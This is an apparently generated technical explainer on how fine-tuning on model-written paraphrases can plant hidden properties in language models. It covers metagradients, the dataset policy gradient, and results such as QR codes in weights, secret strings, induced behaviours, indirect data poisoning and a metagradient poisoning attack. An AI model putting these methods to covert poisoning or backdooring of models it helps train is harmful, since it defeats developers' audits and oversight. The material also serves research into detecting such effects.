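# Implanting hidden properties in language models through fine-tuning on generated data

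## How training text can change a model in ways the text does not show

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a chosen set of examples. The model's output usually comes to resemble the examples, so a model trained on polite answers will answer politely. But fine-tuning can also give a model hidden properties, which the text of the examples neither states nor shows to a reader. These might be a picture stored in the model's numerical weights, a tendency to produce one particular string, or a habit unrelated to the examples' subject. This matters in practice because developers now let models write much of the training text. Whoever controls the writing model can choose among many acceptable wordings, and that choice can give the trained model a hidden property.

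### From text to weights

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Modern models have billions to trillions of them, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 1* of a course on later-stage training. Most of the weights are in a stack of layers that turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final matrix, called the output layer or LM head, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each weight in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds the products. *From Projection to Prediction* (Dong and Chang, 2025) benchmarks output layers with 4,096 weights per row and up to 262,144 rows, or about a billion weights.

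The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. In this example, the loss is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that".

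To lower the loss, a training program computes its derivative with respect to every weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if the weight grew slightly. The full list of derivatives is the gradient. The plainest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − η × derivative

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer sets. If the hidden state is h and the model gives a token probability p, the gradient for that token's row in the output layer is (p − 1)h when the token is correct and p·h when it is not. If the text continues with "all", one step moves the row for "all" toward h with strength 0.56, and moves the rows for "the", "your" and "that" away from h with strengths 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

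Training on a text therefore also changes the rows of tokens that the text does not contain. *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (2014) derives the same rule for an older kind of word-prediction network and notes that each update must go through every word in the vocabulary. The changes also retain information about the text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) proves that the combined update to a token's row records the hidden states that came before that token in training.

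### A toy with two weights

In this example with invented values, a model's hidden state, h, has only two numbers, so each row of the output layer has two weights. The model trains on three sentences that are not about violins, with a learning rate of 0.1, and only the last word of each sentence counts toward the loss. Each time, the model gives the token "violin" a probability of 0.1. Because "violin" is always wrong, each sentence changes the row for "violin" by −0.1 × 0.1 × h.

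| Sentence | Hidden state before the last word | Change to the two "violin" weights |
|---|---|---|
| The soup needs more salt | (2, 1) | (−0.02, −0.01) |
| Rain will arrive by noon | (1, −3) | (−0.01, +0.03) |
| The last bus leaves at six | (1, −1) | (−0.01, +0.01) |
| Total | | (−0.04, +0.03) |

If a weight that fell is shown as a black pixel and a weight that rose as a white one, training on the three sentences produces a two-pixel picture, black then white. Rewording the second sentence as "By noon there will be rain" keeps its meaning but produces a different hidden state, say (−4, 2), which changes the row by (+0.04, −0.02). The total change becomes (+0.01, −0.02), and the picture becomes white then black.

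The sentences are not about violins or pixels. A reader would need the model's weights to predict the picture, because the hidden states depend on them. The reader would also need all three sentences together, because the one about soup lowers both weights, which matches neither picture.

Larger pictures need more text. A 21-by-21 QR code specifies 441 signs. A thousand articles with two acceptable paraphrases each allow 2^1000 different datasets, far more than the 2^441 possible pictures. This count does not prove that every picture has a matching dataset or show how to find one. Real training is also more complicated than the toy example, because the weights change after every step, so the effect of a text depends on what the model trained on before it.

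Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict given texts, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, left 68.5–96% unchanged. The data seems to matter as much as the algorithm, because supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples of a model's own answers also changed few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that a model needs little adjustment to fit text close to what it already writes.

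The claim that every example moves every trained weight describes the gradient well but slightly overstates the change in the stored model, because rounding can erase the smallest updates. There is also an exception in the table that converts input tokens into numbers, where entries for tokens absent from the text get no gradient unless the model uses the same matrix for input and output, as some models do.

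### Optimizers and kinds of fine-tuning

Under SGD, the "violin" row moves in proportion to the probability of "violin". For a token that hardly fits the context, that probability may be one in a million, so the row barely moves. Adam, the other optimizer that matters for hidden properties, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Before taking a step, it divides the first by the square root of the second, which largely cancels the size of the gradient. The step then depends mainly on the gradient's sign and how consistent that sign has been.

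On its first step, Adam moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, provided the gradient is not extremely small. If the toy example's three sentences formed one batch, the two "violin" weights would move by −0.1 and +0.1. If the probability of "violin" were one in a million instead of one in ten, the SGD step would be 100,000 times smaller, but Adam's first step would be almost the same. Small gradients that keep pushing a weight in the same direction can therefore add up to a noticeable change under Adam when the change under SGD would be negligible.

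Developers apply these optimizers in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to predict example texts, usually responses to prompts, with no reward signal. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining but typically leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than users' questions. The learning rate is usually ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model, it peaked at 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

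Continued pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in plain documents, and every token contributes to the loss. Researchers use the terms "SFT" and "continued pretraining" loosely, and they describe several experiments as SFT that are continued pretraining by this definition. The mechanism in the toy example works the same way in both.

Either kind of training can update all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to selected matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 LoRA addition to it has only 65,536 trainable numbers. An addition this small is enough to alter a model's behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small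 open model, on datasets of only about 150 prompts and responses, and induced behaviors unrelated to the training text.

### Why models now write training text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) defines synthetic data as text from existing models or automated pipelines. One reason to use it is the expense of collecting training data, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as computational, financial and social. Another is that a developer can ask a model for exactly the kind of example that is in short supply. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) lists reasoning solutions that passed a correctness check, instructions paired with responses, synthetic textbooks, and model-written critiques for safety training. In the systems it describes, generated text typically made up less than 20% of the training mixture.

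Some developers have since used generated text much more extensively. The RLHF Book reports that large synthetic datasets now work best for instruction tuning on most tasks. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, an open corpus of generated text that was expanded from 50,000 Wikipedia articles and covers a model's entire training.

Rephrasing existing documents is a standard way to generate training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that good mixtures converged on about 30% rephrased text, and that using models with more than roughly eight billion parameters to write the text did not necessarily produce better data. A familiar worry is that such text loses variety, because generated text drifts toward typical patterns and the drift worsens over successive generations of models. This loss is visible in the text, at least statistically. Otherwise, a collection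 of paraphrased encyclopedia articles looks like routine training material, so it is a natural place to look for properties that a reader would miss.

### Where a property sits, and which model has it

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, used a method called the dataset policy gradient (DPG) to train one model, the generator, to write training data for another, the target model. The generator, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, was prompted simply to rephrase Wikipedia articles and keep their content. Its reward for each paraphrase was a metagradient, a measure of how much training on that paraphrase would move a chosen property of the target. The paper reports five experiments. In one, continued pretraining on the paraphrases put a scannable QR code in the output layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. In another it put the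 number 67 there, and in a third it slightly lowered the layer's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In the fourth, the generator began to write in German, Spanish, French or Italian, depending on the run, although the prompt and the articles were in English. In the fifth, it learned to produce a specific 32-character identifier (a UUID) that its prompt did not contain. Unlike the first three results, which are properties of the target model, the new language and the UUID appear in the generated text, where anyone who opened the data would see them.

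The five demonstrations also differ in whether the property is found in the model's weights, its probabilities or its behavior. A picture in the output layer exists only in the weights, and no conversation with GPT-2 would reveal it. Each pixel is the sign of a weight's change, so decoding the picture requires the weights from both before and after training. Other properties are found in the probability that a model gives to certain strings. A model can assign an identifier a much higher probability than chance would suggest and still never print it in ordinary use. Indirect data poisoning targets these probabilities with data that teaches a model a response that appears nowhere in that data. A property can also be found in behavior, the pattern of a model's answers across many prompts. One dataset from Ye and colleagues consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model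 trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Ye and colleagues also list earlier cases, including subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference for an animal from number sequences that another model wrote.

A model's weights determine its output probabilities, which determine its behavior, so a change in behavior always involves a change in the weights. But hundreds of weights can shift in a deliberate pattern without visibly affecting what the model writes.

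| Property | Where it sits | Does the training text show it? | Which model acquires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR code or 67 | Weights | No | Target |
| Lower norm | Weights | No, though the text becomes gibberish | Target |
| Secret response absent from the data | String probability | No | Target |
| Repetitive apologies after everyday questions | Behavior | No | Target |
| Animal preference from number sequences | Behavior | No | Target |
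| Broad misalignment from insecure code | Behavior | Only the flawed code | Target |
| Writing in a new language | Behavior | Yes | Generator |
| A specific UUID | String probability | Yes | Generator |

A dataset can look obviously strange and still hide its effect on a model. Ye and colleagues score these two properties separately. Naturalness is how much a dataset reads like ordinary training data, and surprisingness is how badly an auditor who reads it predicts the effect. The samples that Thrush and colleagues print show the difference. Late in the run for the number 67, the generator still wrote a coherent, if slightly clumsy, biography of a German rally co-driver. The same article came out as strings of unrelated words and code fragments late in the run for the lower norm. Any reviewer would reject this second text on sight, but would not be able to tell from reading it that its effect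 was to lower a matrix's norm.

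## Measuring how much each training example moves a chosen property

Finding training text with a hidden effect requires knowing which texts push a model toward that effect. A metagradient, which the dataset policy gradient uses as its reward, estimates the effect of every text at once with the compute of a few training runs. Measuring each effect directly, by training the model with and without the text, would take 100,000 extra runs for a dataset of 100,000 texts.

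To define it, give each of the n examples in a dataset a multiplier on its loss, the example weight w_i. Normal training sets every example weight to 1. Setting one to 0 removes that example, and setting it to 2 counts the example twice. Let A(w) be the model that results from training with example weights w, and let Φ be the target metric, a number computed from that model. The metagradient is the list of derivatives

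τ_i = ∂Φ(A(w)) / ∂w_i, evaluated where every example weight is 1

If τ_i is 0.04, raising the weight of example i from 1 to 1.01 would raise Φ by about 0.0004. Everything else about the training run stays fixed, including the order of the examples. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for a derivative with respect to anything continuous that a developer sets before training, such as the learning rate.

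The definition requires a metric that is differentiable in the model's weights. A yes-or-no property, such as whether a QR code scans, has no useful derivative, so a researcher has to replace it with a smooth proxy.

### One step of SGD

Suppose that training consists of one SGD step on a single batch. Let θ be the model's weights and g_i the gradient of the loss on example i. The step is

θ_new = θ − η (w_1 g_1 + … + w_n g_n)

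Raising w_i by a small amount moves θ_new by −η g_i times that amount. By the chain rule, the score of example i is

τ_i = −η ∇Φ · g_i

Here ∇Φ is the gradient of the target metric at the new weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The score is positive when training on the example moves the model in a direction that raises Φ.

The "violin" toy example from the previous section has two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose we want the picture "black then white", so the first weight should fall and the second should rise. A simple target metric is Φ = second weight − first weight, whose gradient is (−1, 1).

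| Sentence | Gradient for the two weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The soup needs more salt | (0.2, 0.1) | +0.01 |
| Rain will arrive by noon | (0.1, −0.3) | +0.04 |
| By noon there will be rain | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.06 |

Training on the first two sentences in one batch changes the weights by (−0.03, +0.02), which raises Φ by 0.05, the sum of the two sentences' scores. If the third sentence replaces the second, Φ falls by 0.05. The two versions of the rain sentence have scores with opposite signs.

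Some training programs divide the batch loss by the sum of the example weights. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) sets up the one-step derivative for this version. When worked out, the derivative has g_i minus the batch's average gradient in place of g_i, and the score is divided by the total weight. The subtraction shifts every score by the same amount, and the divisor is the same for every example, so the ranking of the examples does not change.

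The SGD score is also a standard approximation to the influence function, an older tool from statistics. The classical formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. A small increase in w_i then moves the minimum by −H⁻¹g_i per unit of weight, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The influence of the example on Φ is therefore −∇Φ · H⁻¹g_i. Replacing H⁻¹ with the number η gives the one-step SGD score.

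Researchers approximate the Hessian because it has a row and a column for every model weight. For a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, that is about 16 quadrillion entries. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that the metagradient with respect to example weights is exactly the influence function in its original sense. In work on neural networks, though, the term "influence function" usually refers to approximations that ignore the optimizer and the course of training.

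### One step of Adam

Thrush and colleagues note that Adam adds terms to the score even when training lasts only one step, but they do not write these terms out. The calculation is short if Adam starts from a fresh state. Let G be the batch's total gradient for one model weight, the sum of w_i g_i over the examples. On the first step, Adam's running averages contain only this batch, so after the usual correction for starting at zero they equal G and G². The model weight changes by

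−η G / √(G² + r)

The constant r, which Thrush and colleagues set to 10⁻⁹, keeps the calculation stable when G is near zero. Adam has a second constant outside the square root, which is small enough to leave out here.

Differentiating G / √(G² + r) with respect to G gives r / (G² + r)^(3/2), which measures how sensitive the step is to a small change in the gradient. The score of example i adds up the contributions of all the model weights, numbered j:

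τ_i = −η × sum over j of [ ∇Φ_j × r / (G_j² + r)^(3/2) × g_ij ]

This is the SGD score with a sensitivity for each model weight. The sensitivity is 1 for every weight under SGD, but it varies greatly between weights under Adam with r = 10⁻⁹.

| Batch gradient G | Size of the step, as a share of η | Sensitivity to G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32,000 |
| 0.00003 | 0.69 | 12,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 870 |
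| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The sensitivity is high only where the batch gradient nearly cancels because some examples push a weight up about as hard as others push it down. Where the examples mostly push in the same direction, the step is already close to its full size of η, so counting one example slightly more hardly changes it.

A second toy case, with two training examples and two model weights, shows how much the two optimizers' results can differ. Φ is again the second weight minus the first.

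| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from example 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient from example 2 | 0.0005 | −0.00047 |
| Batch gradient | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| Sensitivity under Adam | 1 | 12,000 |

Under SGD, example 1 scores zero because its effects on the two weights cancel in Φ, and example 2 scores +0.00097η. Under Adam, the second weight determines almost all of each score. Example 1 scores about −6.0η and example 2 about +5.7η, so example 1 is strongly harmful under Adam despite its zero score under SGD.

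These large scores are accurate only for small changes in the example weights. Removing example 1 would still raise Φ, but by about 1.7η rather than the 6.0η implied by its score, because this step can't move any model parameter by more than η.

The calculation suggests a possible reason why Thrush and colleagues' scores worked when they computed them through Adam but mostly failed through SGD. When the gradients in a batch nearly cancel for a weight, replacing a few examples can flip the sign of that weight's change, and with it a pixel of a picture in the output layer. Adam's scores concentrate on these weights. Thrush and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also covers only the first step, because after that Adam's running averages include gradients from previous steps, which changes the sensitivities.

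Other work confirms that scores derived for SGD describe Adam training poorly. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed single examples from single training steps of models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They then retrained the models and compared the true effects with estimates. For GPT-2, at a learning rate of 0.00005, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.83 when the estimate modeled AdamW and 0.43 when it assumed SGD. For Llama 3.2-1B, the best correlations were 0.67 for AdamW and 0.33 for SGD.

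In a small image classifier, Deng and colleagues also found that assuming the wrong optimizer accounted for a larger share of the error at low learning rates and when few training steps remained. Thrush and colleagues used low learning rates and at most 96 steps. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports an even wider gap, with correlations of about 0.11 for SGD-based estimates and above 0.99 for estimates that model Adam. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), the data-selection method LESS consistently chose better instruction-tuning data when its scores accounted for Adam's rescaling.

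However, a mismatch between scoring and training cannot fully explain the SGD failures. In most of their SGD experiments, Thrush and colleagues also trained the final target model with SGD, so the scores matched the training, but the data still did not work.

### Many steps

When training lasts more than one step, an example also has an indirect effect, because it changes the model on which every later step acts. Engstrom and colleagues treat the whole training run as one long calculation and apply the chain rule to it from the end. Let s_t be the training state before step t, which consists of the model's weights and, for Adam, the two running averages. Each step computes s_(t+1) from s_t and the example weights. After T steps, the backward calculation goes as follows:

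1. Compute the gradient of Φ with respect to the final state, and call it a_T.
2. Multiply a_T by the derivative of the last step's output with respect to the example weights. Add the results to the scores of the examples in that step.
3. Multiply a_T by the derivative of the last step's output with respect to the state it started from. The result, a_(T−1), is the response of Φ to a small change in that earlier state.
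4. Repeat the second and third operations for each earlier step, back to the start of training.

The third operation follows the recurrence

a_t = a_(t+1) × ∂s_(t+1)/∂s_t

A model with a single weight can show the effect of the recurrence. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and a training value. Training on the value 1 and then on the value 3 moves the weight to 0.1 and then to 0.39. Let Φ be the final weight. The value 3 gets a score of 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29.

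The value 1 moved the weight by 0.1, but the next step closed a tenth of the remaining distance to 3, which reduced the first value's effect by a tenth. Its score is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Counting the first value twice confirms this, since the weight then ends at 0.48 instead of 0.39. A simple dot product of gradients would leave out the factor of 0.9. In a real model trained with SGD, each later step contributes a matrix factor instead, equal to the identity minus η times the Hessian at that step.

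The difficulty is memory, because the backward calculation needs the training state at every step, in reverse order. For a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with Adam, one state has 375 million numbers and takes up 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so storing 96 states takes 144 gigabytes. For a one-billion-parameter model, storing the states from a thousand steps would take 12 terabytes. Ordinary automatic differentiation needs even more memory because it also stores the intermediate results inside each step. Engstrom and colleagues say it would need terabytes even for a toy network that recognizes handwritten digits.

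The REPLAY algorithm saves a few training states and recomputes the others as needed. Training must be deterministic so that rerunning it from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and REPLAY splits each stretch of training into ten segments. It first trains the model, saving a state every 100 steps. It then reruns the last 100 steps, saving a state every ten, and reruns the last ten of those, saving every state. After the backward calculation passes through these ten steps, REPLAY deletes their states and recomputes those for the previous ten steps.

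With T steps and k segments, storage grows in proportion to k log_k T, and the forward computation is equivalent to 1 + log_k T training runs. In this example, the method stores about 30 states instead of 1,000 but needs the forward computation of four training runs instead of one. *GUILD* (2026) applies the method outside language models, to estimate how each demonstration in a robot's training data affects the robot's later performance.

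Differentiating through each training step adds further computation. The step already contains a backward pass, and running a backward pass over that one takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues also could not use the specialized software that speeds up normal training. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom put the total compute at three to five times that of training one model. Each additional metric needs another such calculation, but a single calculation scores every example in the dataset, so the method suits a search for one hidden property among thousands of texts.

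### Why an exact derivative can be useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training setups, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. Repeated multiplication can produce such values. If each step multiplied a small disturbance by 1.1, the disturbance would be about 9,400 times larger after 96 steps. After 1,000 steps, the growth factor would exceed the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

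A finite derivative can also be misleading. If Φ rises and falls sharply as the example weights change, its slope at one point does not predict the effect of a change large enough to matter. Adam's first step is a small example of this. As r shrinks toward zero, the step turns into a sudden jump between +η and −η, so its slope is almost zero on either side of the jump and enormous at the jump.

Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if its metagradient changes only gradually as the settings change. Their test needs three training runs. The first uses the original settings, the second shifts them slightly in a random direction, and the third shifts them again by the same amount. The test then checks whether each model weight moved in the same direction both times, giving more importance to weights that moved further. The result lies between −1 and 1, with higher values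 for smoother training.

Widening a small image classifier, moving its normalization layers ahead of the nonlinear operations, and scaling down its final output made training smoother. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Metagradients also guided changes to the training data better in the smoother setups.

The constant r in Adam is another such setting. For a model that matches images with text, Engstrom and colleagues tuned it to make training as smooth as possible and chose 10⁻¹⁷, far below the 10⁻⁹ that Thrush and colleagues used. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler remedy. They train the model for a few hundred steps before the part of training that the metagradient covers. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so it should usually have this advantage already.

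### How well the scores work

Engstrom and colleagues tested metagradients on a hard data-poisoning problem, in which an attacker may alter a small part of a training set to make the trained model worse overall. They altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures. In each round, they trained a model, computed the metagradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusted the images to raise the model's loss on other images. The final data lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91%. The altered images also lowered the accuracy of an ordinary classifier without the smoothing changes from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the attack does not require the victim to use a metasmooth training setup.

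Words can't change by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so for text the calculation uses example weights instead. Engstrom and colleagues used these weights to choose instruction-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They started with about 270,000 examples, then repeatedly added copies of those scored as helpful and removed copies of those scored as harmful. Accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks rose from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7% with the chosen data. Data chosen by LESS gave no improvement on the same tasks.

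A more direct test is to change the training data and check whether the scores predict the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of a training set, retrained the model each time, and compared the resulting losses with the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, where existing approximations did no better than guessing, and 0.96 for an image classifier, where existing approximations reached 0.25. The predictions became less accurate as the removed portion grew toward 20%.

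In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) obtained a correlation of 0.995 for a 92-million-parameter GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories. The correlation stayed just as high when they removed 5% of the passages, but for an image classifier trained from scratch, it dropped from 0.91 to 0.78. Metagradients seem to work especially well for small fine-tuning runs on text, which most hidden-property experiments use.

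Chen and colleagues also reduced the computation needed to study many metrics at once. The metagradient of a weighted sum of metrics is the same weighted sum of their metagradients, so one replay can measure a mixture of metrics. Their algorithms choose informative mixtures and reconstruct the separate scores from them. The reconstructed scores are much less accurate. With 100 replays for 500 metrics, the best correlation for the language model was 0.55, compared with 0.995 for a full set of 500 replays. The method doesn't help with a search for a single hidden property, but it could reduce the computation needed to check one dataset for many possible effects.

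All these predictions assume that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their separate effects. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, warns that testing with random removals may miss important cases, such as removing many closely related examples. To capture how examples interact, Gunn instead computes higher-order derivatives in random directions during training. The proof that this method works depends on an assumption about how stable training is, and Gunn checked that assumption only on microgpt, a minimal language model.

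A search for hidden properties is also a non-random change to the data, because it pushes every text toward the same goal. Engstrom and colleagues limited the resulting error by changing the data a little at a time and recomputing the metagradients after each change.

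## Training a generator to write the data

Metagradients can rank texts that already exist, but ordinary text may contain little that pushes a model toward a particular picture or string. The dataset policy gradient (DPG) of Thrush and colleagues trains a generator to write such text. Let π_θ be the generator, where θ now stands for the generator's weights. Let D be a dataset that it writes, and A(D) the target model after training on D. The objective is to

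maximize E[Φ(A(D))] over θ, with D drawn from π_θ

where E means the average over all the datasets that the generator might write. Nothing in the objective favors text that is accurate or readable.

### One reward for a whole dataset

A generator picks whole words, so a derivative can't pass back through its choices. Policy gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning, don't need that derivative. The generator writes a text x and receives a reward r, and training then moves its weights in the direction of r × ∇log π_θ(x), where π_θ(x) is the probability the generator gives x. This makes x more likely if r is positive and less likely if r is negative.

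The direct way to apply this is to train a target model on a whole dataset, measure Φ, and use the result as the reward for every text in the dataset. *Learning To Simulate* (2018) used this method to train a policy that chose the settings of a data simulator. The reward was the accuracy of a model trained on the simulator's output.

With a large dataset, a shared reward contains very little information about any one text. Suppose that 98,304 texts affect Φ independently and about equally. The correlation between one text's effect and the shared reward is then 1/√98,304, or about 0.003. Getting as much signal as separate rewards provide would take roughly 98,000 times as many datasets, each with its own training run. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this could take thousands of times as much compute as a typical reinforcement-learning problem for language models.

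Testing small pieces of data one at a time also takes a lot of computation. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers tested every self-edit three times. These 750 fine-tuning runs took about six hours on two H100 processors. At that rate, testing 98,304 paraphrases separately would take about 33 days for a single update of the generator.

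In SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues kept the best self-edit for each passage and trained the model to write similar ones. They chose this method after finding that GRPO (group relative policy optimization, the algorithm in DPG) was unstable for this purpose. After two rounds, the model's self-edits raised accuracy to 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for those it wrote before this training. SEAL can use any reward that researchers can measure, including the number of correct answers, whereas DPG needs a differentiable Φ.

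### One round of DPG

DPG trains the target model once and gives each text its own metagradient as a reward. In the experiment that put a QR code into GPT-2, each round went as follows:

1. The generator wrote four paraphrases of each of 24,576 Wikipedia articles. Each paraphrase had at most 128 tokens.
2. A fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on all 98,304 paraphrases for 96 steps, using 1,024 per step.
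3. The program measured Φ on the trained copy and computed a metagradient for each paraphrase.
4. GRPO compared the four paraphrases of each article and turned their rewards into advantages.
5. The generator's weights moved to make paraphrases with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
6. The program discarded the trained copy of GPT-2.

The generator went through the same articles 200 times and received about 19.7 million rewards from only 200 training runs of GPT-2. Each run started from the original GPT-2, so the picture could not build up from one round to the next. The generator therefore had to learn to write a single dataset that produces the whole picture.

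GRPO computes an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With invented rewards for four paraphrases of one article, the result looks like this:

| Paraphrase | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 |
| D | −0.02 | −1.6 |

Training on C would raise Φ, but no more than training on the average text generated from the same article, so the generator does not learn to write more texts like C. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that comparing answers to the same prompt automatically adjusts for how hard the prompt is. In DPG, comparing texts generated from the same article adjusts for the article's tendency to raise or lower Φ however the generator words it.

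Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so the advantages would be the same if all four rewards were a thousand times smaller. This lets the generator learn from very small metagradients, but it also means that an article whose wording barely matters influences the generator as much as one whose wording matters a lot. GRPO also limits how much the generator gains from changing a token's probability in one update.

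Many reinforcement-learning setups add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior. Thrush and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so the reward did not discourage the generator from drifting into gibberish. The generator did drift into gibberish in the experiment that lowered the output layer's norm. Ye and colleagues also left out the penalty in their version of DPG, which rewrites answers to real questions. But they rejected rewrites that contained forbidden keywords, treating them like rewrites the program could not read.

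The two groups ran DPG at very different scales:

| | QR code | New language or UUID | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA |
| Source texts per round | 24,576 | 256 | 128 |
| Rewrites of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Target training steps per round | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds | 200 | 120 or 360 | 20 to 90 |

### Cross-group batching

Under the simplest reading of the objective, each round uses several separate datasets. With four paraphrases per article, the program can make four datasets, with one paraphrase of every article in each, and train a separate copy of the target model on each dataset. Cross-group batching instead pools the four datasets and trains one copy. Thrush and colleagues used it in nearly all their experiments because it was faster and made little difference to the results. In their comparison for the number 67, batches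 had 256 texts with separate datasets and 1,024 with pooled ones.

Pooling works only if each text has its own reward. If all the paraphrases shared one dataset-level reward, every advantage would be zero and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. Thrush and colleagues therefore kept the four datasets separate in their baseline with dataset-level rewards, and compared all the texts as a single group.

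Pooling also removes one source of noise, since all four paraphrases get their scores from the same trained model. But each paraphrase's score then also depends on the other three versions of the article, because the model trains on them too.

### From example weights to a better generator

A metagradient is computed with respect to the weight of an existing text, but updating the generator changes which texts appear in the next dataset. Thrush and colleagues connect the two with a surrogate objective that predicts a new generator's performance from existing texts.

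Suppose that an old generator, p, wrote the dataset. To imitate a dataset from the new generator, π_θ, give each old text the example weight

w_i = π_θ(x_i) / p(x_i)

If the new generator would write a text twice as often, the text counts twice. The real objective and the surrogate are then

F(θ) = E[Φ(A(D))], with D drawn from π_θ

F′(θ, p) = E[Φ(A(w, D))], with D drawn from p

In F′, the texts stay fixed and θ affects only their weights, so the ordinary chain rule applies. A small change in θ changes w_i by w_i ∇log π_θ(x_i) per unit, and a small change in w_i changes Φ by the metagradient τ_i. The gradient of the surrogate is therefore

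∇F′ = E[ sum over i of τ_i w_i ∇log π_θ(x_i) ]

At each update, the data comes from the current generator, so p equals π_θ and every w_i is 1. The update is then a policy gradient in which each text's reward is its metagradient. On average, it follows the gradient of F′ exactly, and the approximation comes from using F′ instead of F.

The two objectives differ because reweighting a text and writing it more often affect the variance of the gradient differently. Suppose the old generator writes a certain text once in every 100 texts and the new one writes it twice. A batch of 100 texts from the new generator contains two copies on average, each with weight 1, while a batch from the old generator contains one copy on average, with weight 2. The text adds the same average gradient in both cases, but the variance of the weighted number of copies is about 4 in the reweighted batch and 2 in the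 new generator's batch. For a text that the new generator writes less often, reweighting lowers the variance instead.

A reweighted training run and a real one therefore update the target model in the same direction on average, but with different amounts of noise. The theorem by Thrush and colleagues bounds the effect of this difference.

### The error bound

Suppose that the target model trains for T steps of SGD, with learning rate η and B texts per batch. Under the theorem's assumptions, the largest possible difference between ∇F and ∇F′, whatever the current generator, is

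O(η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) + √(ηT))

The letter O means "at most a constant times", and the constant does not depend on η, B or T. The approximation therefore improves with smaller learning rates, larger batches and shorter training runs.

The proof replaces each SGD run with a continuous random process that has the same average motion and noise. The error from this replacement shrinks as the steps get smaller and the batches larger. The proof then compares the continuous versions of real and reweighted training, which have the same average motion. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as the proof assumes, this motion never drives them apart. They separate only because their noise differs, and this difference contributes the √(ηT) term.

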